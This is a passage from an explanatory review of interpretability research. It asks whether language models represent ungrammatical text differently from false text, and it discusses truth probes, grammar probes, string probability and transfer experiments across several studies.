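# Do language models represent ill-formed text differently from false or incorrect text?

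## Ill-formed, false and incorrect text, and how to compare them inside a model

A language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is in a piece of text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing. Most of that writing is grammatical and much of it is true, but it also contains typing errors, garbled sentences, broken programs, false claims and bad arguments. Each of these changes which words are likely to follow, so training favours networks whose internal state reflects them in some way.

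Researchers study that internal state by training small classifiers on the numbers a model computes while it processes text. These classifiers can distinguish true statements from false ones, and grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. It remains a question whether the model represents these two distinctions separately. If it doesn't, a falsehood detector will also flag true sentences that are ungrammatical.

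### Three kinds of failure

Text is ill-formed when it breaks a rule that one can check without knowing the facts or the task, such as a rule of grammar, inference or a programming language. A statement is false when it is well-formed but the facts contradict it. An output, such as a program or an answer, is incorrect when it is well-formed but fails its task.

| | English | Code | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
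| Ill-formed | "The city of Denver are in the United States." | `print("hello"` with no closing bracket | "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. So it rained." |
| False | "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." | A comment promising ascending order above a line that sorts in descending order | "All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly." |
| Incorrect | "Sydney", as the answer to a question about Australia's capital | A function meant to return the largest number in a list that returns the smallest | A sound proof that a number is even, where the exercise asked for a proof that it is prime |

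The penguin argument is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, but one premise is false. The rain argument is invalid even if it did rain. Falsehood doesn't fit code well, because only statements about a program, not the program itself, make claims about the world. The natural comparison for code is therefore between ill-formed and incorrect code.

Some text is hard to classify as ill-formed or false. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) cites two strings that the linguist Noam Chomsky used in 1957, "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Only the second breaks the rules of English grammar. The first is grammatical but meaningless, and it is not obvious that "false" is the right word for it.

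A program that crashes only when it runs is another borderline case. The line `len(5)` is valid Python syntax, but running it raises an error because a number has no length. We can therefore tell that the program failed without knowing what it was for. A language that checks types in advance would reject the same mistake before running anything, so the border between ill-formed and incorrect code depends on the language.

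Whether text is well-formed depends on the unit being judged, and an argument can be ill-formed even if all its sentences are grammatical. An example is "Every multiple of four is even. Six is even. So six is a multiple of four." The first two sentences are true, but the step from them to the conclusion breaks a rule of inference. It breaks the same rule if eight replaces six, even though the conclusion is then true.

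A sentence can also be both ill-formed and false, if we give it the truth value of its corrected version. "The city of Denver are in Vietnam" breaks a rule of agreement, and the corrected sentence, "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", is false. An experiment that varies form and truth independently has to assign truth values to ill-formed sentences in this way.

### Activations, probes and interventions

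A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then rewrites these lists in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. It can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries (8,192 in one much-studied 70-billion-parameter model). *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the last token's activation draws on every token before it. Researchers therefore usually look for a property of the whole sentence at its last token, which is often a full stop.

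A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The simplest choice of weights is the difference θ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the mean activation for true statements and μ₀ is the mean for false ones. The probe's score for a centred activation x is then θ · x, and a statement is classified as true if its score is positive. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. They preferred it to logistic regression, the standard way of fitting such weights, because logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from other properties that vary in the data. This tilt can improve classification while moving the weights away from the direction the researcher wants to find.

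A probe with thousands of weights can succeed for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned, so it needs controls. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, refitted their probes with shuffled labels and counted a probe as successful only if it beat the shuffled version in a statistical test and by a margin of at least 5%. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and fitted truth probes to its activations, which reached an AUC of 0.50 to 0.58. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Every probe reached 1.0 with the trained weights, so the separation came from the model's training and not from the probe.

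Cosine similarity compares the directions of two difference vectors a and b. It is a · b divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out that activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, fewer than 100 in their data, and that the thousands of others add noise to the cosine. When they reweighted the cosine by how much the data vary along each direction, it predicted how well a truth probe from one dataset would work on another with an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect prediction), compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. A low plain cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model represents two properties differently.

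Transfer tests the same thing more directly, by fitting a probe on one contrast and measuring how well it classifies another. An AUC near 1 means the probe carries over, 0.5 means it does no better than chance, and a value well below 0.5 means it gets the new contrast backwards. Even when transfer fails, the contrasts may share a direction that the probe missed because it was fitted to only one of them. Ying and colleagues found that probes fitted to ordinary true and false statements performed close to chance on some kinds of lying, but a single probe fitted to all the data together did well throughout.

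Reading a property from activations does not show that the model's output depends on it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations while the model runs. In steering, they add a vector to the activations and check whether the output shifts as predicted. In ablation, they set the component along some direction to zero to see what depended on it.

### The truth direction

Marks and Tegmark gave the best-known demonstration that language models represent truth as a direction. They used the LLaMA-2 models, now several generations old, and built datasets from templates: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'", and comparisons of numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They made further datasets by negating these statements with "not" or joining two of them with "and" or "or". They chose easy facts so that a failure would reflect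 the model's representation rather than gaps in its knowledge.

To find which activations to study, they ran a model on a false statement (Chicago is in Canada) and swapped in activations, one position at a time, from a run on a true one (Toronto is in Canada). Swaps shifted the model's verdict at the city's name, at the statement's last word and closing punctuation, and at the very end of the prompt. Activations at the end of the statement formed a true cluster and a false one when plotted along their two directions of greatest variation. Probes fitted only on number comparisons then classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy in the two larger models.

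Steering also worked. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones, adding a difference vector from the city statements scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Subtracting it from true statements scored 0.97.

True sentences may also be more probable, so a probe that appears to detect truth might only be detecting probability. Marks and Tegmark tested this in two ways. First, they used negated datasets, in which truth and probability are negatively correlated (−0.63 and −0.89). For example, "France" is a probable next word after "The city of Paris is not in", but it makes the sentence false. They also trained probes on text with no factual content that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance at identifying true statements where truth and probability diverged.

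They did not run a similar check for whether text is well-formed. Their templates all produce grammatical sentences, whether the statement is true or false. They warn that some test statements borrowed from earlier work are malformed, but they don't label which ones. The closest they have to an ill-formed set is the text with unlikely endings, where the 100th-choice last word may make the sentence ungrammatical or just odd. So the truth direction, as first established, separates true from false among well-formed statements.

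A model may develop a direction that separates true from false text because it helps with prediction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reproduced such a direction in a one-layer toy model. In their training data, true statements appeared alongside other true statements and false alongside false, so representing whether a text had been false so far helped the model predict the rest. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later came to separate true from false. The same reasoning should apply to form, since a page with one garbled sentence probably has more. Whether form and truth would share a direction remains open, and might depend on how often sloppy writing and false writing occur together, which the toy model did not address.

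### One axis, two axes, or an overlap

A model could represent these failures in three simple ways. It could have one shared axis for "something is wrong", on which bad grammar and false content shift an activation in the same direction. It could have separate axes, so that a sentence's position on one doesn't predict its position on the other. Or the axes could partly overlap.

Our toy example uses four sentences about Denver and a model whose activations each have two numbers. We fit a truth probe on the two well-formed sentences, whose activations are (2, 0) and (0, 0). The difference vector is (2, 0), the midpoint is (1, 0), and the score of an activation (x, y) is 2(x − 1). We assume that bad grammar moves an activation by a distance of 2, in a direction that depends on the hypothesis.

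| Sentence | Shared axis | Separate axes | Overlapping axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "…is in the United States" | (2, 0), score 2 | (2, 0), score 2 | (2, 0), score 2 |
| "…is in Vietnam" | (0, 0), score −2 | (0, 0), score −2 | (0, 0), score −2 |
| "…are in the United States" | (0, 0), score −2 | (2, −2), score 2 | (0.8, −1.6), score −0.4 |
| "…are in Vietnam" | (−2, 0), score −6 | (0, −2), score −2 | (−1.2, −1.6), score −4.4 |
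| Cosine of truth and form vectors | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| AUC of the truth probe when used to tell well-formed from ill-formed | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If falsehood and ill-formedness share an axis, the truth probe gives the true but ungrammatical sentence the same low score as the plain falsehood. The two sentences have the same activation, so no probe could tell them apart. It would be surprising if this held exactly in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the open question is how much false and ill-formed text overlap in the way they differ from true, well-formed text.

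Grammar doesn't affect the probe's score when the axes are separate. When they overlap, the true but ungrammatical sentence scores just below the threshold, so a little noise could change its classification.

The test needs both ill-formed and false sentences to distinguish a shared axis from overlapping axes. If it had used only true sentences, the AUC would have been 1 in either case.

Each of the top two rows of the table has the same entry in every column, because all three hypotheses agree about well-formed sentences. True and false well-formed sentences therefore can't distinguish the hypotheses, however many are used, and a probe fitted on them could give ill-formed sentences any score. Both fitted points have 0 as their second number, so the weights (2, 0), (2, 3) and (2, −3) classify them equally well. If the axes are separate, those weights give "The city of Denver are in the United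 States" scores of 2, −4 and 8. A fitting method has to choose among such weights, and a difference vector sets the second weight to zero, but this choice is a convention and not evidence about ill-formed text.

A subtler problem arises if the model also computes a quantity that is +1 when truth and form agree (true and well-formed, or false and ill-formed) and −1 when they disagree. This quantity tracks truth perfectly among well-formed sentences, so any sensible fit to them will give it weight, but its sign is reversed among ill-formed sentences. If it varies as much as the truth signal itself, the two cancel and every ill-formed sentence scores exactly zero.

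Negation shows that the worry is practical. A training set of affirmative statements doesn't contain the word "not", just as it doesn't contain bad grammar. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but beat chance on all six in the far more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Whether the probes generalized depended on the model and could only be determined by testing.

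There is some reason to expect a model's representations of ill-formed and false text to overlap. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences in which moral goodness and grammatical correctness varied independently. For instance, they described a kidney donation with no errors, with one, or with four. People's ratings of the two qualities were uncorrelated (0.05), but in Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammatical difference vectors correlated at up to 0.75. Moral content shifted a sentence's position along the grammar vector, but grammar did not shift its position along the moral vector. The same model also rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop at −3.77, on a scale from −10 to 10. Ratings from some larger or closed models showed little of this effect, so it is not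 a fixed feature of language models. The study tested moral badness rather than falsehood, but it shows that a vector built to capture grammar can also capture another kind of badness.

Representations that overlap can still have both shared and specific directions in the same model. Ying and colleagues found truth directions that worked across every domain they tried. After removing these, they found others that worked in one domain but dropped to near chance elsewhere. The form vector in the toy example can be read the same way, as 1.2 units along the truth axis plus 1.6 units along a direction of its own.

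### Four senses of "differently"

"The model represents ill-formed text differently from false text" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Representing two properties differently can mean that they are separately readable, so a probe for one works without simply detecting the other. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports grammar probes that beat string probability (the probability a model assigns to a whole sentence) at picking out grammatical sentences but did substantially worse than string probability at picking out plausible ones. This suggests that the probes are selective for grammar. It doesn't show how far apart the underlying directions are, since two directions with a cosine of 0.6 can still support two different probes.

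It can mean that the directions differ, which is what cosines and transfer tests measure, with the cautions already given.

Representing two kinds of text differently can mean that the two properties appear at different layers. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) measured how far anomalous sentences stood out from normal ones at each layer of RoBERTa, an older type of model. Grammatical anomalies stood out from layers 3 and 4, and anomalies of meaning only from about layer 9. Violations of common sense did not stand out at any layer. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* reports the same pattern but adds that the model's final accuracy was similar for all three, so the model had information about common sense that the layer-by-layer measure did not detect. The angle between two vectors can also depend on the layer. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026)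 compared truth vectors for the same statements with and without supporting context. The two vectors were nearly at right angles in early layers and much closer in direction in the middle layers, so a study of a single layer could have found either result.

Lastly, it can mean that the two properties have different effects on what the model writes. How well a direction classifies truth is a poor guide to its effect on the model's output. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along their most general truth direction, which classified truth well everywhere they tested it, and the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones fell slightly. Most of the narrow directions raised that preference. Marks and Tegmark found the reverse. The vector from their likely and unlikely endings classified truth badly, but steering with it in the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.70 on the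 scale where 1 is a complete switch from false to true. They could not explain why it worked so well.

Interventions can also reveal an overlap that affects a model's output. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of Qwen's middle-layer activations, the model's grammar ratings moved closer to human ratings. Moral content had been interfering with the model's grammar ratings. Ablation, which only removes the component, had not given them reliable results, and they were not certain why.

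## Ungrammatical sentences compared with unlikely ones

Training rewards a language model for giving high probability to text that people write. People rarely write "The dogs was barking", so a trained model will usually find it less probable than "The dogs were barking". A model that seems sensitive to grammar might therefore only represent how unlikely a sentence is. A probe meant to detect ungrammatical sentences would then be detecting unlikely ones, and it would also flag grammatical sentences with unusual content.

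### Probable errors and improbable sentences

An ungrammatical sentence can be more likely than a grammatical one, because some errors are common and most correct sentences are rare. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about a key. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical because the verb should agree with "key". People often make this mistake when a plural noun such as "cabinets" comes right before the verb. The other sentence is grammatical and describes a key so badly rusted that it was impossible to fit into the keyhole. People almost certainly write the ungrammatical sentence more often, so a good model of what people write should give it far more probability. The grammatical sentence is also longer, which widens the gap because each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability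 by another number below one.

Futrell (2026) reports that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, assigns a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ to the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" and 2⁻⁵⁵ to the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired", so the ungrammatical sentence is about 64 times as probable. "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", a grammatical variation on Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", has a probability of only 2⁻⁹⁰. Any probability threshold low enough to classify it as grammatical would also misclassify "Snails died the old", which is about two trillion times as probable.

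Probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better when the two say nearly the same thing. GPT-2 gives the sentence about flavorless thoughts eight times the probability of the same words in reverse order. It gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty".

Researchers usually test models on minimal pairs, two sentences that differ as little as possible apart from an error in one of them. The standard English collection is *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs covering twelve areas of grammar. One pair contrasts "Many girls insulted themselves" with "Many girls insulted herself", and another "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over". Linguists wrote templates, and a program filled them from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, keeping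 length and wording nearly constant within each pair. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

Twenty people checked a sample of the pairs. Their majority verdict matched the labels 96.4% of the time, and individual verdicts matched them 88.6% of the time. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, compared with 61.2% for a simple model based on counts of five-word sequences.

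*Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes BLiMP's templates because the sentences they produce are often implausible and vary little in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had acknowledged that some sentences are implausible ("Sam ran around some glaciers"), but argued that the implausibility affects both sentences in a pair equally and so can't explain a difference between them.

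### Message and grammar in one number

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, turned this informal argument into a mathematical one. They treat a sentence s as the result of someone trying to express a message m, either following the rules of the language (g = 1) or making an error (g = 0). The probability of the sentence adds up all the ways it could have come about:

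P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over every m and g.

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. They also assume that errors are rare, with a probability ε that depends little on the message. Nearly all the probability of a grammatical sentence then comes from people who meant its message and expressed it correctly, so P(s) ≈ P(m). An ungrammatical sentence s′ that is one error away has a probability of roughly (ε/K) · P(m), where K is the number of different errors the writer could have made. In logarithms:

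log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) − log(K/ε)

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the message term and leaves only the penalty for the error, log(K/ε). This is why minimal pairs work, and they have to be minimal because the terms for two different messages would not cancel.

For example, suppose ε is 1/100 and K is 10, so that an error makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable. If people write about one moon 5,000 times as often as about several, the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" will be five times as probable as the grammatical "The moons emerge". These numbers are invented, but Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 does assign a higher probability to "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge".

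The researchers derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The first is that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair should be correlated across pairs, because both contain log P(m). If grammar alone determined probability, all ungrammatical sentences would have a probability near zero, whatever their content. The predicted correlation was strong in both languages, and it generally weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning. The researchers measured this similarity with a separate model that represents sentences as points in space.

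The second prediction is that, within a pair, the drop in log probability should correlate with the drop in how acceptable people find the sentence, because the plausibility of the message cancels out of both drops. Ratings on a seven-point scale confirmed this in both English and Chinese. The correlation should also be weaker for pairs that differ more in meaning. It was weaker in English, but not clearly in Chinese, where the pairs varied less in how much their meanings differed, which may have hidden the effect.

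The third prediction is that probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not compared in pairs. For example, an error might again make a sentence a thousand times less probable, while the probabilities of messages follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of five powers of ten. The grammatical sentence is then more probable in every pair, so accuracy on pairs is 100%. But a random grammatical sentence is more probable than a random ungrammatical one only about 66% of the time, an AUC of 0.66, because differences between messages are often larger than the effect of the error.

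The real results looked similar. GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B got about 80% of the English pairs right, but their AUC on the pooled sentences never exceeded 0.75. Hu and colleagues also tried four adjusted scores, some of which corrected for length or for rare words. Two scores that average over the sentence's tokens did best, but they still separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly.

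### The dispute over what probability reveals

Critics had taken the same overlap as evidence against language models. One, quoted by Hu and colleagues, calls the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to such models. Others argue that people can judge whether a sentence is grammatical without seeing a matched alternative, and that a model with real grammatical knowledge should be able to do the same.

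In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) tested whether bad grammar has a distinctive effect on the probabilities that language models assign. They changed the endings of 50 ordinary sentences, such as one about John craving a glass of cold water. One version reversed the last two words ("water cold"), another was grammatical but odd ("cold tears"), and a third was grammatical but meaningless ("cold laptops"). They expected the reversal to reduce probability the most. But in seven of eight models its effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of the odd ending, and in the eighth the odd ending had the larger effect. The meaningless ending reduced probability more than the reversal did in all eight models.

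They compare the problem to judging from a diner's grimace whether a dish has too much salt, when too much oregano could produce the same grimace. This is a sound objection to inferring that a sentence is ungrammatical from its low probability when nothing else is known about it.

On Hu and colleagues' account, "cold tears" lowers a sentence's probability because people rarely crave tears, while "water cold" lowers it because people rarely put an adjective after its noun. The first changes the message and the second changes only the form. The account doesn't predict which reduction should be larger, so a difference in their sizes is a weaker objection to minimal pairs. Both sides agree that probability is not grammaticality, but they disagree about whether a comparison that holds the message constant can reveal what a model has learned about grammar.

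Neither side's experiments can show whether a model represents ungrammatical sentences differently from unlikely ones. String probabilities are outputs, though Leivada and colleagues describe them as internal representations, and each combines message and grammar in a single number. The activations that produce this number could still represent message and grammar separately.

### A grammar probe trained on damaged sentences

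Wang and colleagues looked for such a separation with a linear probe. They wanted to keep the human-labelled benchmarks for testing, so they made their own training data from 50,000 sentences of Wall Street Journal text and Project Gutenberg books. A program damaged each sentence in one of three ways:

- It inserted one to five random words ("They had to Krenz do it").
- It deleted one to five words ("Good lad; I'll you").
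- It shuffled five neighbouring tokens ("you reading Spencer Have been?").

The probe takes the activation hᵢ at a sentence's last token and computes pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here pᵢ is the probe's estimate that the sentence is intact. The label yᵢ is 1 for an original sentence and 0 for a damaged one, and fitting the probe means finding the weights w and the constant b that minimize

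−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖².

The sum penalizes the probe for scoring damaged sentences high or intact ones low, especially when it does so confidently. The last term penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set. Wang and colleagues chose α and the layer using a held-out fifth of the synthetic data. The best layers were generally in the middle of the network.

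Deleting or shuffling words doesn't always make a sentence ungrammatical. Deleting "old" from "The old man slept" leaves a grammatical sentence, and shuffling can turn "the dog chased the cat" into "the cat chased the dog", which changes only the meaning. When Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 damaged sentences, it accepted about 6% of them, and it rejected about 6% of the originals. It was judging overall acceptability, so the results don't show how many damaged sentences it rejected for their meaning rather than their form.

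Random damage also makes most sentences less probable. A probe could therefore do well on the training data by detecting nonsense or improbability. Only tests on other data can show whether it learned something more specific.

Wang and colleagues ran those tests on six base models (models not trained to follow instructions), two each from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with one to nine billion parameters. Besides BLiMP, they used two other English benchmarks. CoLA has 10,657 unpaired example sentences from linguistics publications. SyntaxGym has sets of related sentences, such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people" and the same sentence with "know".

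| Benchmark and measure | String probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, share of pairs correct | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

Each range covers the 95% confidence intervals of all six models. String probability here means the average log probability per token, which worked better than the total. The probe did better on every benchmark, although its lead was small in OLMo-3-7B, where its accuracy on BLiMP pairs was only about one percentage point higher.

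On BLiMP, the probe's advantage is mostly larger for pooled sentences than for pairs. This is clearest for errors like "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In Gemma-2-2B, string probability got 93% of these pairs right, but its AUC on the pooled sentences was only 0.64. The probe got 99% of the pairs right and had an AUC of 0.97. On Hu and colleagues' account, string probability has a poor AUC because of variation between messages, so the probe's high AUC suggests that its score depends much less on the message.

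The probe got more pairs right than string probability for words like "ever", which need a suitable context (80–91% against 67–72%), but it did worse in all six models on sentences that leave out a noun, and on pronouns such as "themselves". A probe trained on randomly damaged sentences may learn little about these last two constructions.

Wang and colleagues also reversed the experiment. Probes trained on BLiMP's specific errors and tested on the randomly damaged sentences reached an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. The activations therefore represent subtle errors and crude damage in partly similar ways, although crude damage is much easier to detect.

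### Where string probability wins

The probe did worse than string probability at picking out plausible sentences, as mentioned earlier, and this is the most direct evidence against the rarity-detector explanation. The three benchmarks that tested this use pairs of grammatical sentences, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". If the probe were just a cleaner measure of probability, it should have done better than string probability here too.

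The probe may still respond somewhat to plausibility, since it could do worse than string probability and still do better than chance. Plausibility is also different from truth. "The actor won the battle" describes an unusual event that could have happened, whereas "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false. Wang and colleagues did not test false statements, so their results don't show whether a grammar probe would give the Denver sentence a low score.

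### Other languages and a handful of neurons

A probe trained on English might have learned which English word sequences are normal. To test this, Wang and colleagues applied the English probes, without retraining, to six other languages. They left out the OLMo models, which have little ability in other languages. The table gives the AUC for the smallest and largest of the four models tested.

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B: string probability | Llama-3.2-1B: probe | Gemma-2-9B: string probability | Gemma-2-9B: probe |
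|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Italian | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The probe matched or beat string probability throughout the table, though its lead in the small Llama model was often tiny. Dutch is a partial exception, because string probability did better in all four models when the task was to choose between the two sentences of a minimal pair. It led by 86% to 84% in Gemma-2-9B and by 82% to 73% in Gemma-2-2B. This fits Hu and colleagues' account, in which pairing removes the variation between messages that otherwise makes string probability less accurate. But the probe did better on Chinese pairs, so pairing doesn't always favor string probability.

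Probes trained on the other languages transferred less well. In Llama-3.2-1B, their AUC on unseen languages was between 0.49 and 0.60. Wang and colleagues suggest that English dominates the model's representations because it dominates the training text. But the team trained these probes on the benchmarks rather than on 50,000 damaged sentences, so the type of data used to train the probes could also explain the difference.

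They then tested how much of the network a grammar probe needs. They joined the last token's activations from all layers into one long list of numbers, which they call neurons, and fitted a probe with a penalty that forces most weights to exactly zero. They kept only 0.01% of the neurons, about ten, and a new probe fitted to these still worked well on BLiMP.

Information about grammar seems to be widespread in the model, with a few neurons carrying an unusually large share. The ten selected neurons came from many layers, and random sets of ten also carried some of this information, though less. The experiment did not change the selected neurons while the model ran, so it doesn't show that the model's output depends on them.

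### Probability in the same activations

If the grammar probe were measuring probability, it would rank sentences in much the same order as string probability does. Wang and colleagues compared the two orders using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.09 (Llama-3.2-1B on SyntaxGym) to 0.47 (OLMo-3-7B on CoLA). Both scores tend to be higher for grammatical sentences, so we should expect some correlation even if they have nothing else in common.

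A low correlation would mean less if the activations contained little information about probability, because no probe could then have used it. Wang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear regression on undamaged sentences to predict the average log probability of the text so far from activations at the layer they had chosen for the grammar probe. On the three English benchmarks, its R² was between 0.51 and 0.68 using only the last token and between 0.55 and 0.73 using every token. The grammar probe could therefore have used information about probability, but its score ranks sentences quite differently from probability.

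The same finding makes another experiment harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave the grammar probe the sentence's log probability as an extra input, and this did not consistently improve its performance. Perhaps probability provides no information about grammar beyond what is in the activations. But the probe could also have already extracted the useful part of the probability from the activations, in which case its score partly measures probability.

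The low correlations could also be consistent with a more refined version of the rarity explanation, in which the probe detects the single most surprising word in a sentence. A grammatical error often makes one word very surprising, whereas string probability averages over the whole sentence, so such a probe would detect unlikeliness but correlate only weakly with string probability. The plausibility results count against this version, because "battle" is a surprising word after "The actor won the", and the probe was poor at such pairs. A stronger test would use sentences chosen so that the grammatical ones are not generally more probable than the ungrammatical ones, as Li and Kim did with their own probes.

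## Ungrammatical sentences compared with false ones

A probe that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences could be responding to anything that makes a sentence bad, including a false claim. Li and Kim tested this directly by running their grammar probes on grammatical sentences, some true and some false. They also took probes fitted on true and false statements and tested them on ungrammatical sentences. The probes rarely transferred in either direction, but the results don't rule out a partial overlap.

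### Fitting the grammar probes

Li and Kim studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, Llama and Qwen3 families. They avoided chat models, whose training text may include conversations about grammar.

They took each model's last-layer activation at the sentence's final punctuation mark. They subtracted the average activation for that mark so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting whether the sentence ended in a full stop or a question mark. They fitted each mass-mean probe to 1,600 sentences and repeated this 100 times with different random samples.

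A successful probe had to beat one with shuffled labels by at least 5 points. Li and Kim chose this margin after fitting probes at the word just before an error, where the sentences in a pair do not yet differ in grammar. Those probes scored between 2.62 points below the shuffled version and 1.65 points above it, so a lead of 5 points is unlikely to be noise. The threshold is still low, and in five of the strongest models, the successful English probes averaged 66.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

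The probes worked on kinds of error they had not been fitted on. Li and Kim fitted one probe per model on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets of BLiMP. The probe succeeded on 13.4% of the sets for the smallest Pythia model and 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

They also fitted probes on one BLiMP set, such as one about words like "ever", and tested them on another, such as one about verb agreement. Forty sets gave 1,600 combinations per model. The success rate averaged 55.9% across models, from 7.8% in the smallest Pythia model to 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out combinations where both sets cover the same area of grammar lowered the rate by only about 2 percentage points.

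To check that the probes were not detecting rare sentences, Li and Kim trained them on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth, reversing the usual relation between grammar and probability. A probe that learned to detect probability from this data should do no better than chance on ordinary test sentences. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, and it rose by 6.12 points in one. Except in the smallest models, nearly every combination that had succeeded before succeeded again.

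### Transfer between grammar and truth

Li and Kim then collected 26 datasets that contrast sentences by something other than grammar. Eleven are true/false datasets from Marks and Tegmark, including the statements about cities and translations, some of their negated versions, and the number comparisons. Six contrast more plausible events with less plausible ones. The other nine divide grammatical sentences by human ratings, such as how easily a sentence brings an image to mind.

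| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Success rate, mean over 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Grammar | 55.9% |
| Grammar | The 26 other contrasts | 11.2% |
| The 26 other contrasts | Grammar | 11.5% |

Li and Kim don't report the success rate for the truth datasets alone. Their only breakdown by dataset is a heatmap for GPT-2 Large, which they show because grammar and the other contrasts transferred most strongly in that model. They say the successes were concentrated in a few datasets and almost absent from the rest, so the rate for truth could be well above or below the average.

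The average still implies that grammar probes succeeded on truth in at most about 26% of cases (11.2% × 26/11), the rate if every success had been on one of the 11 truth datasets. The same calculation gives a maximum of 27% for truth probes tested on grammar. Both limits are less than half the rate at which grammar probes transfer to other grammar datasets. They apply to the average over all 25 models, so an individual model could exceed them.

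A low rate of transfer is informative only if the models represent truth, and Li and Kim don't report how often truth probes succeeded on other truth datasets. Eight of their models have fewer than a billion parameters. Marks and Tegmark chose their statements for models with at least seven billion, and a model with 14 million parameters probably can't match most cities to their countries. Failures in the smallest models are therefore weak evidence about whether grammar and truth share an axis.

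The success criterion also counts a probe as a failure if it consistently scores false statements above true ones, even though this reversal would show that the two vectors are related. Such a reversal could easily happen with the negated datasets, because a grammar probe that responds slightly to familiar combinations of words would score the false "The city of Paris is not in France" above the true "The city of Paris is not in Japan".

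Because 11% is still above zero, Li and Kim conclude that their grammar vectors mix grammaticality with a weaker signal of general acceptability, meaning how natural people find a sentence for whatever reason. They ran two more tests to find out how much the probes depend on general acceptability.

### Bad grammar in nonsensical sentences

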